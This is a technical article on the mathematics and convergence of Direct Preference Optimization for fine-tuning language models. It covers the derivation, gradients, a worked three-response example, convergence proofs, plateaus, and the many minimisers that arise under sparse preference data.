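# Convergence of Direct Preference Optimization: global optima, plateaus and the implicit reward

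## What DPO optimises and what reaching the optimum means

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards responses like the ones they pick. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and derived that, in an ideal case, both methods have the same optimal model. Researchers disagree about how much of this result holds in an actual training run, which has a finite set of labels, a network of fixed size and a limited number of gradient steps.

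### Preference pairs and two-stage RLHF

The data for both methods are preference pairs: a prompt x, a preferred response and a rejected response. A pair records which response won and nothing about the size of the win. To get from such choices to a score, RLHF and DPO both usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Every response y has a reward r(x, y), and the chance of a win depends only on the difference in reward:

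P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Equal rewards give a chance of 0.5, a lead of one unit gives 0.73, and a lead of two units gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these chances, and the derivation of DPO uses this fact.

RLHF starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model. Developers then fit an explicit reward model, a separate network that outputs a score for a response, by making the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. After that comes reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.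 In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, π, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

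The procedure works, but it needs several models, and the policy has to generate new text throughout training. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), the reinforcement-learning stage also needs engineering to guard against policies that exploit flaws in the reward model, control response length, reduce variance and tune sensitive settings. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were struggling to reproduce the pipeline in the open when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and that most open models called "aligned" had only had supervised fine-tuning.

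### The derivation

DPO rests on a formula for the policy that solves the RLHF objective. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average, over the policy's responses, of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) ].

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so one divides it by its sum, the normalising constant Z(x). That only adds a term, −log Z(x), which no choice of policy can alter. The solution is therefore

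π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This target policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. The formula is exact but of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write.

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

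r(x, y) = β · log [ π_target(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

The awkward constant is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference β · log Z(x) cancels. What remains is an expression for the raters' choices that contains two policies and no reward model:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β · log [ π_target(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β · log [ π_target(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] ).

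The last step puts the trainable policy in the place of the unknown target and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. The quantity β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] now plays the part of the reward, hence its name, the implicit reward. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, define the margin as the trained model's log-probability gap minus the reference model's gap:

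margin = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

The DPO loss for a preference pair is −log σ(β · margin), and training minimises its average over the data. Computing the loss requires four log-probabilities per pair, two of which come from the frozen reference model and can be cached. Training doesn't require generating text or training a second network.

Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt form an equivalence class, with the same preference probabilities and the same target policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can represent every such class, so the change of variables loses no generality. Their proof allows the policy for each reward to take any form. This matters a great deal because a real network may not be able to represent that policy.

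### The gradient

How fast the loss pushes on a pair follows from the chain rule. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, states it in terms of the margin: the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −β · σ(−β · margin). A gradient-descent step on a single pair therefore moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−β · margin) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ].

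The bracket is a direction that raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and the factor in front is its weight. The weight lies between β/2 and β when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, which makes the margin negative, and falls from β/2 towards zero as a positive margin grows. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight β/2. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weighting and found that the model could degenerate.

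The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so training can lower it while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster.

### A running example

A toy case with one prompt and three possible responses illustrates these quantities. The true rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, the reference model gives each response probability 1/3, and β is 1. The rewards and uniform starting point come from a counterexample by Gopalan and colleagues.

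| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Target probability | Implicit reward at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.31 |
| B | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.69 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | −1.31 |

The target probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e¹, e² and e⁰. Each implicit reward equals the true reward minus log Z, which is 1.31, so the difference in implicit reward between any two responses equals the difference in true reward. Under Bradley–Terry, raters prefer B to A with probability 0.73, B to C with probability 0.88 and A to C with probability 0.73.

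The target policy does not always answer B. A policy that did would get a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of log 3, or 1.10, for a score of 0.90, which is lower than both the reference model's 1.00 and the target's 1.31. The target favours B more strongly as β gets smaller. At β = 10 it gives B a probability of only 0.37, barely more than the reference model does, while at β = 0.1 it gives B more than 0.9999.

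The policy stays at the target because the pushes from opposing labels cancel. The margin of B over A there is 1, so a label in favour of B pushes the margin up with weight σ(−1) = 0.27, and a label in favour of A pushes it down with weight σ(1) = 0.73. Since 73% of labels favour B and 27% favour A, the average gradient is zero, even though the gradient from each label is not close to zero. Because the labels disagree, the loss does not go to zero either. Averaged equally over the three pairs, it starts at 0.69 and reaches its minimum at 0.51.

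### Three questions about the optimum

The claim that DPO "reaches the optimum" may concern optimisation, statistics or human values, and a run can succeed in one sense and fail in another.

Whether gradient descent minimises the loss depends on the step sizes, the shape of the loss and the length of the run. The clearest results are for a tabular policy, which is an idealised policy with a free parameter for every response. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) prove convergence to the target at known rates for this case in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. A language model is a parametric policy with billions of parameters, but far fewer than there are possible prompts and responses. All responses share these parameters, so a step that helps one pair also affects thousands of others.

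Whether minimising the DPO loss yields the target policy depends on which loss is meant. The population loss averages over the true preference probabilities, 0.73 and 0.88 in the example, and a tabular policy that minimises it over all three pairs is exactly the target. The empirical loss uses the labels in the dataset. If a single rater judges each pair once and picks B over A, B over C and A over C, the empirical loss has no minimum at any finite margin. It keeps falling towards zero as the policy moves all its probability onto B, far past the target's 0.665. Real datasets are closer to this case than to one where the true probabilities are known. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the vast majority either have one rater per pair or publish only the majority verdict, so the proportions that the derivation needs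 are missing.

Limited expressiveness can also break the link. Gopalan and colleagues consider a policy with a single parameter θ, whose probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Matching the target's ratio of A to C requires θ = 1, but matching its ratio of B to C requires θ = −2. No value of θ does both, so the model is misspecified for this reward. Even infinite, clean data cannot lead to the target, because the model cannot represent it.

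Even a perfect optimiser may reach a target policy that people didn't want. The target depends on a Bradley–Terry reward, a particular pool of raters, a reference model and the developer's choice of β. If raters on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no Bradley–Terry reward can represent their preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. The Bradley–Terry assumption also affects whether it matters which responses are sampled for comparison. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) observe that under Bradley–Terry the population optimum can be the same whichever responses are sampled. They call this invariance fragile, because with general preferences the choice of samples can change the learned policy.

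### Why training can stand still

A plateau is a region where the gradient is zero or too small to move the policy, even though the policy has not reached the target. In discussions of DPO, the word refers to several situations that call for different remedies.

One cause is missing data. If raters in the example compare only A with C, the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to C's. The target policy gives the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy with 0.724 on A, 0.010 on B and 0.266 on C, which almost never produces the best response. Every policy with the same ratio has the same loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "flat plateau" over the responses that the reference model can produce but the data do not contain. Longer training does not help, because the loss is already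 at its minimum. Distinguishing between these policies requires new comparisons or an extra term in the loss.

Saturation affects pairs in the data. With β = 1, a pair's weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so a pair that the model already separates widely hardly contributes to the gradient. Some saturation is harmless and even intended, since it concentrates training on the pairs that the implicit reward still gets wrong. It becomes a problem when the weights shrink before the policy has moved as far as it should.

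The gradient can also be too weak from the beginning. A pair's weight at the start is β/2, so a very small β means very small steps, even though a small β lets the policy move further from the reference model at the minimum of the loss. When β/2 is too small for updates to have an effect, the policy stays where it began. Kruzhilov calls this range a dead zone. A higher learning rate can partly compensate for a small β, but it would not help with missing data.

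At a saddle point, the gradient is exactly zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Plateaus in deep reinforcement learning can occur near such points. *Ray Interference (2019)* defines a plateau as a point where the learning curve turns from concave to convex, and locates these points close to saddles. The evidence for saddle points in DPO is weak. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) mapped the gradient as a function of the two responses' probabilities and remarked that, where both are high, small gradients could make saddle points hard to escape. But by their own formula, the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability is positive whenever that probability is above zero, so this region has small gradients but no saddle points. Chen, He and colleagues show that, for tabular policies, the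 DPO problem is convex with a unique solution if every response can appear in the data, so it has no saddle points. A neural network could still introduce some through the way its parameters combine, but they would be a property of the network, not of the DPO loss.

These cases are hard to tell apart in a training log. A run that has reached the true optimum looks much the same, since its loss also levels off above zero.

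### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Loss values are a poor guide to what the model will write, so researchers also count how many pairs it gets right, using two measures. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Reward accuracy is the share in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, meaning the margin is positive.

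Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can disagree on a single pair. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response probability 0.02 and the rejected one 0.20, and training changes these to 0.05 and 0.10. The preferred response is now 2.5 times as likely as before, and the rejected one half as likely. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.92 and −0.69, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the model is still twice as likely to produce the rejected response, so the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy.

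Chen, Malladi and colleagues regard ranking accuracy as the more important of the two in practice, because users receive samples from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model. This is fair as a point about behaviour, but a wrong ranking does not prove that training has missed the target. They also show that a perfectly optimised policy's odds of the preferred response over the other equal the reference model's odds times (α / (1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer the preferred response. In the pair above, the reference odds are 0.1. If 73% of raters favour the preferred response and β is 1, the target odds are 0.27, so the target policy ranks the pair wrongly. With β = 0.1, the same share of raters would multiply the reference odds by about 22,000 and reverse the ranking. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without β and the reference model's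 own ranking.

### DPO in 2026

DPO is still in regular use, mostly as one of several training stages and increasingly on fresh samples. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models, places it after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the DPO stage, the 8-billion-parameter model went through only online DPO, in which the current policy generates responses and a judge model picks the best and worst for each prompt. Online DPO alone gave short, brittle answers on the 70-billion-parameter model, so its developers ran ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset first. The preference stage raised the average over the project's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. *Ministral 3* (2026) places online DPO straight after supervised fine-tuning and uses a reward model to rank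 two samples from the current policy. Both recipes bring back text generation during training and a separate model that scores responses, both of which DPO had made unnecessary.

Lambert lists other models from the second half of 2025 that used DPO, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, LFM2 and, in a mixed form, Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can achieve better results. Accounts of convergence disagree about whether DPO's limit comes from the loss, the data or the optimisation.

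Shi and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the DPO loss reaches the RLHF optimum if the policy is tabular and the data cover every response. Kim and colleagues argue that with incomplete coverage the loss has many minimisers, some of which are bad policies. According to Kruzhilov, training stalls before the minimum, at a margin that depends on β and on the smallest update that still counts. Gopalan and colleagues argue that the minimum itself is the wrong policy whenever the model cannot express the true reward.

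## The case that DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF

On the most favourable reading, DPO fits a reward model just as RLHF does, and fitting it also yields the optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, describes DPO as producing an optimal solution to the RLHF objective for the given data and β. Under ideal conditions, this follows from convexity, because the population loss has only one minimum, at the target policy. Other proofs bound the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach that minimum.

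### Why the population loss has a single minimum

Take one pair of responses to a prompt, let p be the true probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂, and let d be the difference between their implicit rewards. The pair's average loss is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

The loss has slope σ(d) − p and second derivative σ(d) · (1 − σ(d)) with respect to d. The second derivative is always positive, so the loss is convex in d and reaches its minimum where σ(d) = p. At that point, the policy implies the same win probability as the raters' choices. If Bradley–Terry holds, p equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), so d equals the true difference in reward at the minimum.

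The population loss is a sum of per-pair losses, each weighted by how often its pair is compared. Each of these losses is convex in d, the difference between the pair's implicit rewards. Since d is linear in those rewards, the sum is convex in them too. The true rewards minimise every pair's loss at once, so they minimise the sum under any weights, although the weights change how steep it is.

The second derivatives show that there is no other minimum. Chen, He and colleagues write the curvature of the loss, when the implicit rewards move in a direction v, as

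sum over pairs of μᵢ · μⱼ · σ′(r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ) · (vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where μᵢ is the chance of sampling response i, r̂ᵢ is its implicit reward and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. If every μᵢ is positive, this is zero only when all the vᵢ are equal, so the only change that leaves the loss at its minimum is to add the same constant c to every implicit reward. A policy has no freedom even there. Its probabilities, π_ref · e^((r + c)/β), have to sum to one, and only c = −β · log Z(x) achieves that, which gives the target policy. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same argument for preferences that come from a numerical utility.

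For a tabular policy, which has one logit per response, differences in implicit reward are also linear in the logits, so gradient descent minimizes a convex loss. The compared pairs only need to link all the responses, which is a weaker condition than full support. If raters compare A with B and B with C, the two reward differences also fix the difference between A and C.

In the running example, the implicit rewards at the target differ by exactly as much as the true rewards, so they reproduce the raters' win probabilities for all three pairs. Each pair's loss has zero slope there, so the target remains the minimum even if 90% of the comparisons are between A and C.

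When Bradley–Terry fails, however, the minimum depends on how often each pair is compared. Suppose raters preferred B to C only 73% of the time, instead of 88%, and the other two probabilities stayed the same. No rewards fit all three probabilities, so the minimum is a compromise. It gives B a probability of 0.57 if the three pairs are equally common, but 0.51 if nine comparisons in ten are between B and C. The optimum also depends on the loss. According to *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), if a squared loss replaces the logistic loss, a response's optimal reward is, up to a constant, its average win probability against the sampled responses, and so depends on which responses are sampled.

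### An objection about the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. This condition fails for the earlier pair with reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20. With β = 1 and 73% of raters choosing the preferred response, the RLHF-optimal policy still gives the rejected one a higher probability.

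The equivalence still holds for such a pair. DPO's derivation uses only the change in the log-probability gap relative to the reference model, and that change equals the reward difference divided by β whether or not the final gap is positive. Minimizing the population DPO loss and maximizing the RLHF objective therefore both give odds of 0.27 for this pair.

In their theorem, Yang and colleagues contrast RLHF, which stops at those odds, with DPO, which keeps widening the margin. DPO does widen the margin without limit on an empirical loss when every label for a pair favors the same response, but it would also do so with a well-aligned reference model. Their objection applies better to the target that both methods share, which can rank a pair in the wrong order.

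### How fast gradient descent gets there

Shi and colleagues analyse the speed of convergence for a tabular policy with K possible responses and exact gradients. They track the error in each reward difference,

δ(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] − [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training starts at the reference model, where r̂ is zero, so the initial errors are simply the true reward differences. Let Δ(y, y′) be the corresponding error in probability: the true chance that y beats y′ minus the chance that the policy implies. If both responses come from a uniform distribution and the step size is 1/(β²K), one gradient step gives

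new δ(y, y′) = δ(y, y′) − (4/K) · sum over y″ of [Δ(y, y″) − Δ(y′, y″)].

A gradient step raises a response's implicit reward if the response wins more often than the policy implies, and lowers it if the response wins less often.

The factor of 4 is the reciprocal of the logistic function's steepest slope, which is 1/4 at zero. If the slope were 1/4 everywhere, each Δ would be a quarter of the corresponding δ, the sum would be K/4 times δ(y, y′), and a single step would remove the whole error. But the slope decreases away from zero, to 0.197 at a difference of 1, so each step corrects only part of the error.

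Shi and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the first step reduces every error to at most 0.214. Differences in implicit reward then never exceed 1.214, and the sigmoid's slope at that point ensures that each further step multiplies the largest error by at most 0.588. After T steps, no error exceeds 0.588^T, which is under 0.005 after ten steps. β does not appear in the bound because the step size compensates for it.

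They also use these errors to bound how far the trained policy's RLHF score falls below the best possible score. The gap is at most the average of δ(y, y′), with y drawn from the target policy and y′ from the trained one. If every error is below 0.005, the policy's score is therefore within 0.005 of the optimum.

The bound does not cover the running example, whose rewards range from 0 to 2, but the same update still works. The largest error falls from 2 to 0.37 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.0003 after ten. The probability of B rises from 0.33 to 0.61 after one step and 0.64 after two, then settles at 0.665. The update is guaranteed to converge for any finite range of rewards because the loss is convex and the step size is small enough for the loss's maximum curvature.

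This speed depends on an effective step size that grows with K. Shi and colleagues multiply the gradient by 2K² before applying the step size, which makes the effective step on the average loss 2K/β². This is harmless with three responses, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and at an ordinary learning rate the number of steps would have to grow in proportion to K.

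### Faster sampling and noisy gradients

Convergence is linear when the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, as it does here. Shi and colleagues prove that uniform sampling cannot do better in general. Their counterexample has three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1 and a uniform reference model. The logistic slopes at the three reward differences are 0.243, 0.224 and 0.197, and no single step size can cancel the errors at all of these slopes. At the standard step size, the slowest-shrinking part of the error keeps about 17% of its size per step near the optimum, so convergence is still linear, though much faster than the bound of 58.8% guarantees.

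Different sampling removes the obstacle. If each pair is sampled with probability proportional to 1/σ′(d), where d is its true reward difference, then frequency times slope is the same for every pair, and one step size cancels the whole linear part of the error. The remaining error is at most half the square of the previous largest error, so convergence is quadratic. Because 1/σ′(d) = 2 + e^d + e^(−d), a mixture of two kinds of pairs produces the right frequencies. Some pairs are drawn uniformly. The others combine a response drawn in proportion to e^r, where r is its reward, with one drawn in proportion to e^(−r), so they usually compare a high-reward response with a low-reward one.

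Nobody knows the true reward during training, so Shi and colleagues also analyse a version that uses the current implicit reward instead. That version's guarantee is only slightly weaker.

| Steps | Uniform sampling | Mixed, true reward | Mixed, implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.5 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

The entries are upper bounds on the largest error: 0.588^T, 0.5^(2^T − 1) and 0.611^(2^T − 1).

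In practice, developers estimate gradients from samples. For unbiased estimates with a noise scale s below 1/576, Shi and colleagues prove that the mixed samplers bring the root-mean-square error below 14s in about log₂(1/s) steps. The guarantee does not extend to zero error. The version based on the implicit reward also has to discard some of the pairs on which the policy has moved far.

They have no such result for uniform sampling and leave the question open. Noise can push implicit rewards so far apart that the logistic curve is nearly flat there, and their proof no longer guarantees that the error shrinks once a difference exceeds about 1.76. This limitation applies to a fixed, large step size. If the steps shrink over time, classical results on stochastic gradient descent still give convergence on a convex loss with a single minimum, but more slowly.

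The noise limit is also very strict. In the running example, meeting it with random pairs, each labeled once, would take about 1.3 million labels per step. Convergence may well tolerate more noise than the proof allows. In simulations with 20 responses, Shi and colleagues found that the mixed samplers kept their advantage under noisy gradients, although sampling variance kept the error from falling below a certain level.

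### Log-linear policies and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A tabular policy learns nothing about one response from another. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study log-linear policies, which do share parameters. Each response has a fixed vector of features ψ(x, y), and its probability is proportional to e^(θ·ψ(x, y)), where θ is a vector of trainable weights. The normalising sum cancels within a pair, so the DPO loss becomes

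−log σ( β · θ·[ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)] − β · log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is logistic regression with a fixed offset, and it is convex in θ.

To show that gradient descent converges quickly, Nika and colleagues use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. A loss L with minimum value L_min satisfies it if, for some constant c > 0 and every θ,

½ · ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ c · (L(θ) − L_min).

The gradient can then be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, which rules out saddle points and plateaus at higher losses. Suppose also that the gradient changes at a rate of at most S. A gradient step of size 1/S then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖² / (2S), which by the PL condition is at least a fraction c/S of the excess loss above the minimum. After t steps, at most (1 − c/S)^t of the initial excess is left. The argument also holds when many solutions share the same minimum loss.

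Nika and colleagues apply this to n preference pairs, with a projection after every step that keeps the length of θ at most B. They conclude that the squared distance to the minimiser of the empirical loss shrinks like (1 − β/n)^t, up to constants. They also prove geometric rates for both stages of RLHF. Taken at face value, the DPO rate means that halving the squared distance would take about 69,000 steps with 10,000 pairs and β = 0.1. They measure distance only along directions in which the features of compared responses differ, so the result does not cover other directions.

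Their proof of the PL condition has a gap. The gradient is a sum of one vector per pair, and the proof relies on its squared length being at least the sum of the individual squared lengths. That is false when the vectors point in opposing directions, and in the running example they cancel completely at the target. The powers of β in the appendix also differ from those in the theorem, so the stated dependence on β is unreliable.

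The PL condition still holds, for a simpler reason. While θ stays within the bound, differences in implicit reward are also bounded, so the slope of the logistic function stays above a fixed positive value. The loss therefore curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction that the data cover, which implies the PL condition.

Either way, the guarantee weakens quickly as B grows. In the constants of Nika and colleagues, c shrinks and S grows exponentially with β(B + J), where J measures how strongly the reference model favours one response in a pair. J is zero for a uniform reference model. In that case, the guaranteed progress per step, c/S, changes as follows relative to its value at βB = 0.5.

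| βB | Largest possible difference in implicit reward | c/S from the constants of Nika and colleagues | c/S from the slope argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00000002 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0000000000001 | 0.01 |

The simpler argument gives a much milder decline, caused by saturation, but it is still exponential in the long run. A tight bound on θ does not avoid this decline, because it can exclude the target. With features of length at most 1, as in the proof, βB must be at least 1 to represent the running example's rewards, which span two units.

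### What the proofs assume

A language model trained on one label per pair meets the conditions of these proofs only in part.

- Rewards are bounded and preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Finite rewards are a mild assumption. The range from 0 to 1 behind the rate of 0.588 is more restrictive, since it means that no response beats another more than 73% of the time, but convergence without that rate needs only a finite range. Bradley–Terry itself is an assumption about people, and training cannot make it true.

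- The data cover every response. Taken literally, this fails for any language model, since a dataset contains a handful of responses per prompt. Log-linear policies need much less. Shi and colleagues note that a small set of responses can suffice if their features span the whole feature space. A neural network also generalises across responses, but these proofs do not extend to its changing features.

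- The loss uses the true preference probabilities. This fails when each pair has a single label, and a tabular policy would simply fit the labels. Shared parameters help, because labels on similar pairs average out. For log-linear policies, Nika and colleagues derive a statistical error of order d/(βn) for d features and n pairs, which is small when pairs far outnumber features. They add that large language models are usually in the opposite situation.

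- Gradients are exact, or unbiased with little noise. Random batches give unbiased gradients of the empirical loss. During the first pass through the data they are also unbiased for the population loss, because every label is new, but later passes reuse the same labels. The noise is far above the limit in the proofs for mixed samplers.

- The policy class contains the target. A tabular policy always satisfies this, but a policy with fewer parameters may not, as the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues showed. Nobody can check directly whether a given network can express the raters' reward, because the true reward is unknown.

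## The case that the loss has many minimisers, including bad policies

The argument for a single minimum holds only if comparisons link all the responses to a prompt and the labels for each pair occur in their true proportions. Preference datasets usually meet neither condition because they contain only a few responses per prompt, often just two, and one label per pair. On such data, the DPO loss has many minimisers, including policies that almost never produce a response that a rater preferred.

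### Responses outside the data

Kim and colleagues prove that any minimiser yields many others when the data omit some of a prompt's possible responses. One can multiply the probabilities of all the prompt's responses in the data by a common factor that keeps their sum below one, then spread the remaining probability over other responses in any way. The new policy is also a minimiser because the factor cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of any two compared responses.

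Suppose raters in the running example compare A with B many times and never look at C. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.582, whenever the policy makes B 2.72 times as likely as A. All three of these policies meet that condition.

| Policy | A | B | C | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.31 |
| Gradient descent from the reference model | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 1.12 |
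| Nearly all on C | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.990 | −1.02 |

The last policy gives the worst answer 99% of the time, yet it has the same DPO loss as the target. Its RLHF objective is different, because that objective averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the policy's own outputs. Moving to C incurs a KL divergence of 1.04 and brings almost no reward. The two methods differ most on text that the reference model would never produce. Kim and colleagues point out that the RLHF optimum gives such text zero probability, whereas a DPO minimiser may give it any probability if it is absent from the data.

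Minimisers can differ by more than the lemma's common factor. If raters compare A with B and D with E, but no comparisons link the two pairs, each pair can have its own factor. Yang and colleagues therefore require a connected comparison graph before they extend results about pairs to the whole policy. If a prompt has only one labelled pair, the loss does not determine the probability of any response outside that pair.

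However, a flat loss does not push the policy towards C. The gradient along the flat direction is zero, so training a tabular policy from the reference model raises B's logit by 0.5, lowers A's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged, which gives the middle row of the table. According to Kim and colleagues' theorem, the probability of an unseen response stays the same after a gradient step. In a softmax policy it shifts a little, here from 0.333 to 0.307, because the probabilities must sum to one. In practice, a bad answer that the reference model often gives will remain common.

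A network's shared parameters make the outcome harder to predict. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. But a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. This generalisation may help or harm, and the loss has no term that would correct it.

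### One label per pair

Missing comparisons leave the loss flat even if the preference probabilities are exact. Sparse labels cause a separate problem: as in the earlier single-rater case, the loss has no minimum at a finite margin. For a pair with one label it is

log(1 + exp(−β · margin)),

where β only sets the scale. To bring the loss down to 0.01, the margin has to be 4.6 at β = 1 and 46 at β = 0.1. At no positive β does the loss start to rise again, so nothing in it holds the policy to the reference model.

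Having more raters judge each pair makes an infinite margin less likely, but the improvement is slow. If k out of n raters choose the preferred response, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(k / (n − k)) / β, which is finite unless they all agree. In the running example, 88% of raters prefer B to C, but a panel of ten would still be unanimous for B 28% of the time.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed RLHF and DPO as special cases of one general objective. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), under Bradley–Terry, DPO corresponds to maximising an average of log(q / (1 − q)), minus the KL penalty, where q is the probability that one response beats another. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the log term as much as raising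 it from 0.5 to 0.91, and at q = 1 the term is infinite, which outweighs any finite KL penalty. A single label, taken at face value, gives an estimate of q = 1. The survey reports that Azar and colleagues demonstrated the resulting overfitting in a synthetic bandit experiment, which uses a small fixed set of responses.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the DPO minimiser moves towards the reference model as β grows if all preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. But with two responses and one label per prompt, they find that the minimiser does not depend on the reference model at any β.

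If the labels rank all the responses, as in the earlier case with B over A, B over C and A over C, driving the loss to zero leads to one limiting policy, which always answers B. When the labelled pairs share no responses, many policies minimise the loss. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has one parameter per response. They prove that every global minimiser has an infinite margin on every pair, whatever the value of β. As a corollary, the minimisers are exactly the policies that give every rejected response probability zero and every preferred response a positive probability. Any remaining probability can be spread in any way over responses outside the dataset. After a single label for B over A, a policy with 0 on A, 0.01 on B and 0.99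 on C has a loss of exactly zero, and so does a policy that always answers B.

A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so these minima lie at infinity and training can only approach them. Fisch and colleagues write that β can slow this approach but "cannot alter the final destination". They argue that the setting is realistic because most datasets have one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. This is persuasive for a network that can fit every label. But if the network treats two pairs as nearly the same and their labels disagree, the loss has a finite minimum for both.

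### Which minimiser gradient descent approaches

Since the loss does not choose among these policies, the choice falls to the optimiser and the network. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, characterise it under two assumptions. The first is linearisation: each pair's margin changes in proportion to the change in the parameters, with the slopes fixed at their initial values. Every pair then has a fixed feature vector,

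Φ = β · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)], evaluated at the reference model,

and DPO becomes logistic regression on these vectors. The second assumption is separability, which means that some single direction in parameter space increases every pair's margin at once.

Under these assumptions, the parameters keep moving further from their starting point, and the direction of the total update converges to the maximum-margin direction, which raises the lowest margin most per unit of distance. This happens because, once margins are large, a pair's gradient weight is close to β · exp(−β · margin), so the pairs with the smallest margins dominate every further step. In the limit, the update direction is a combination of the feature vectors of these few support pairs.

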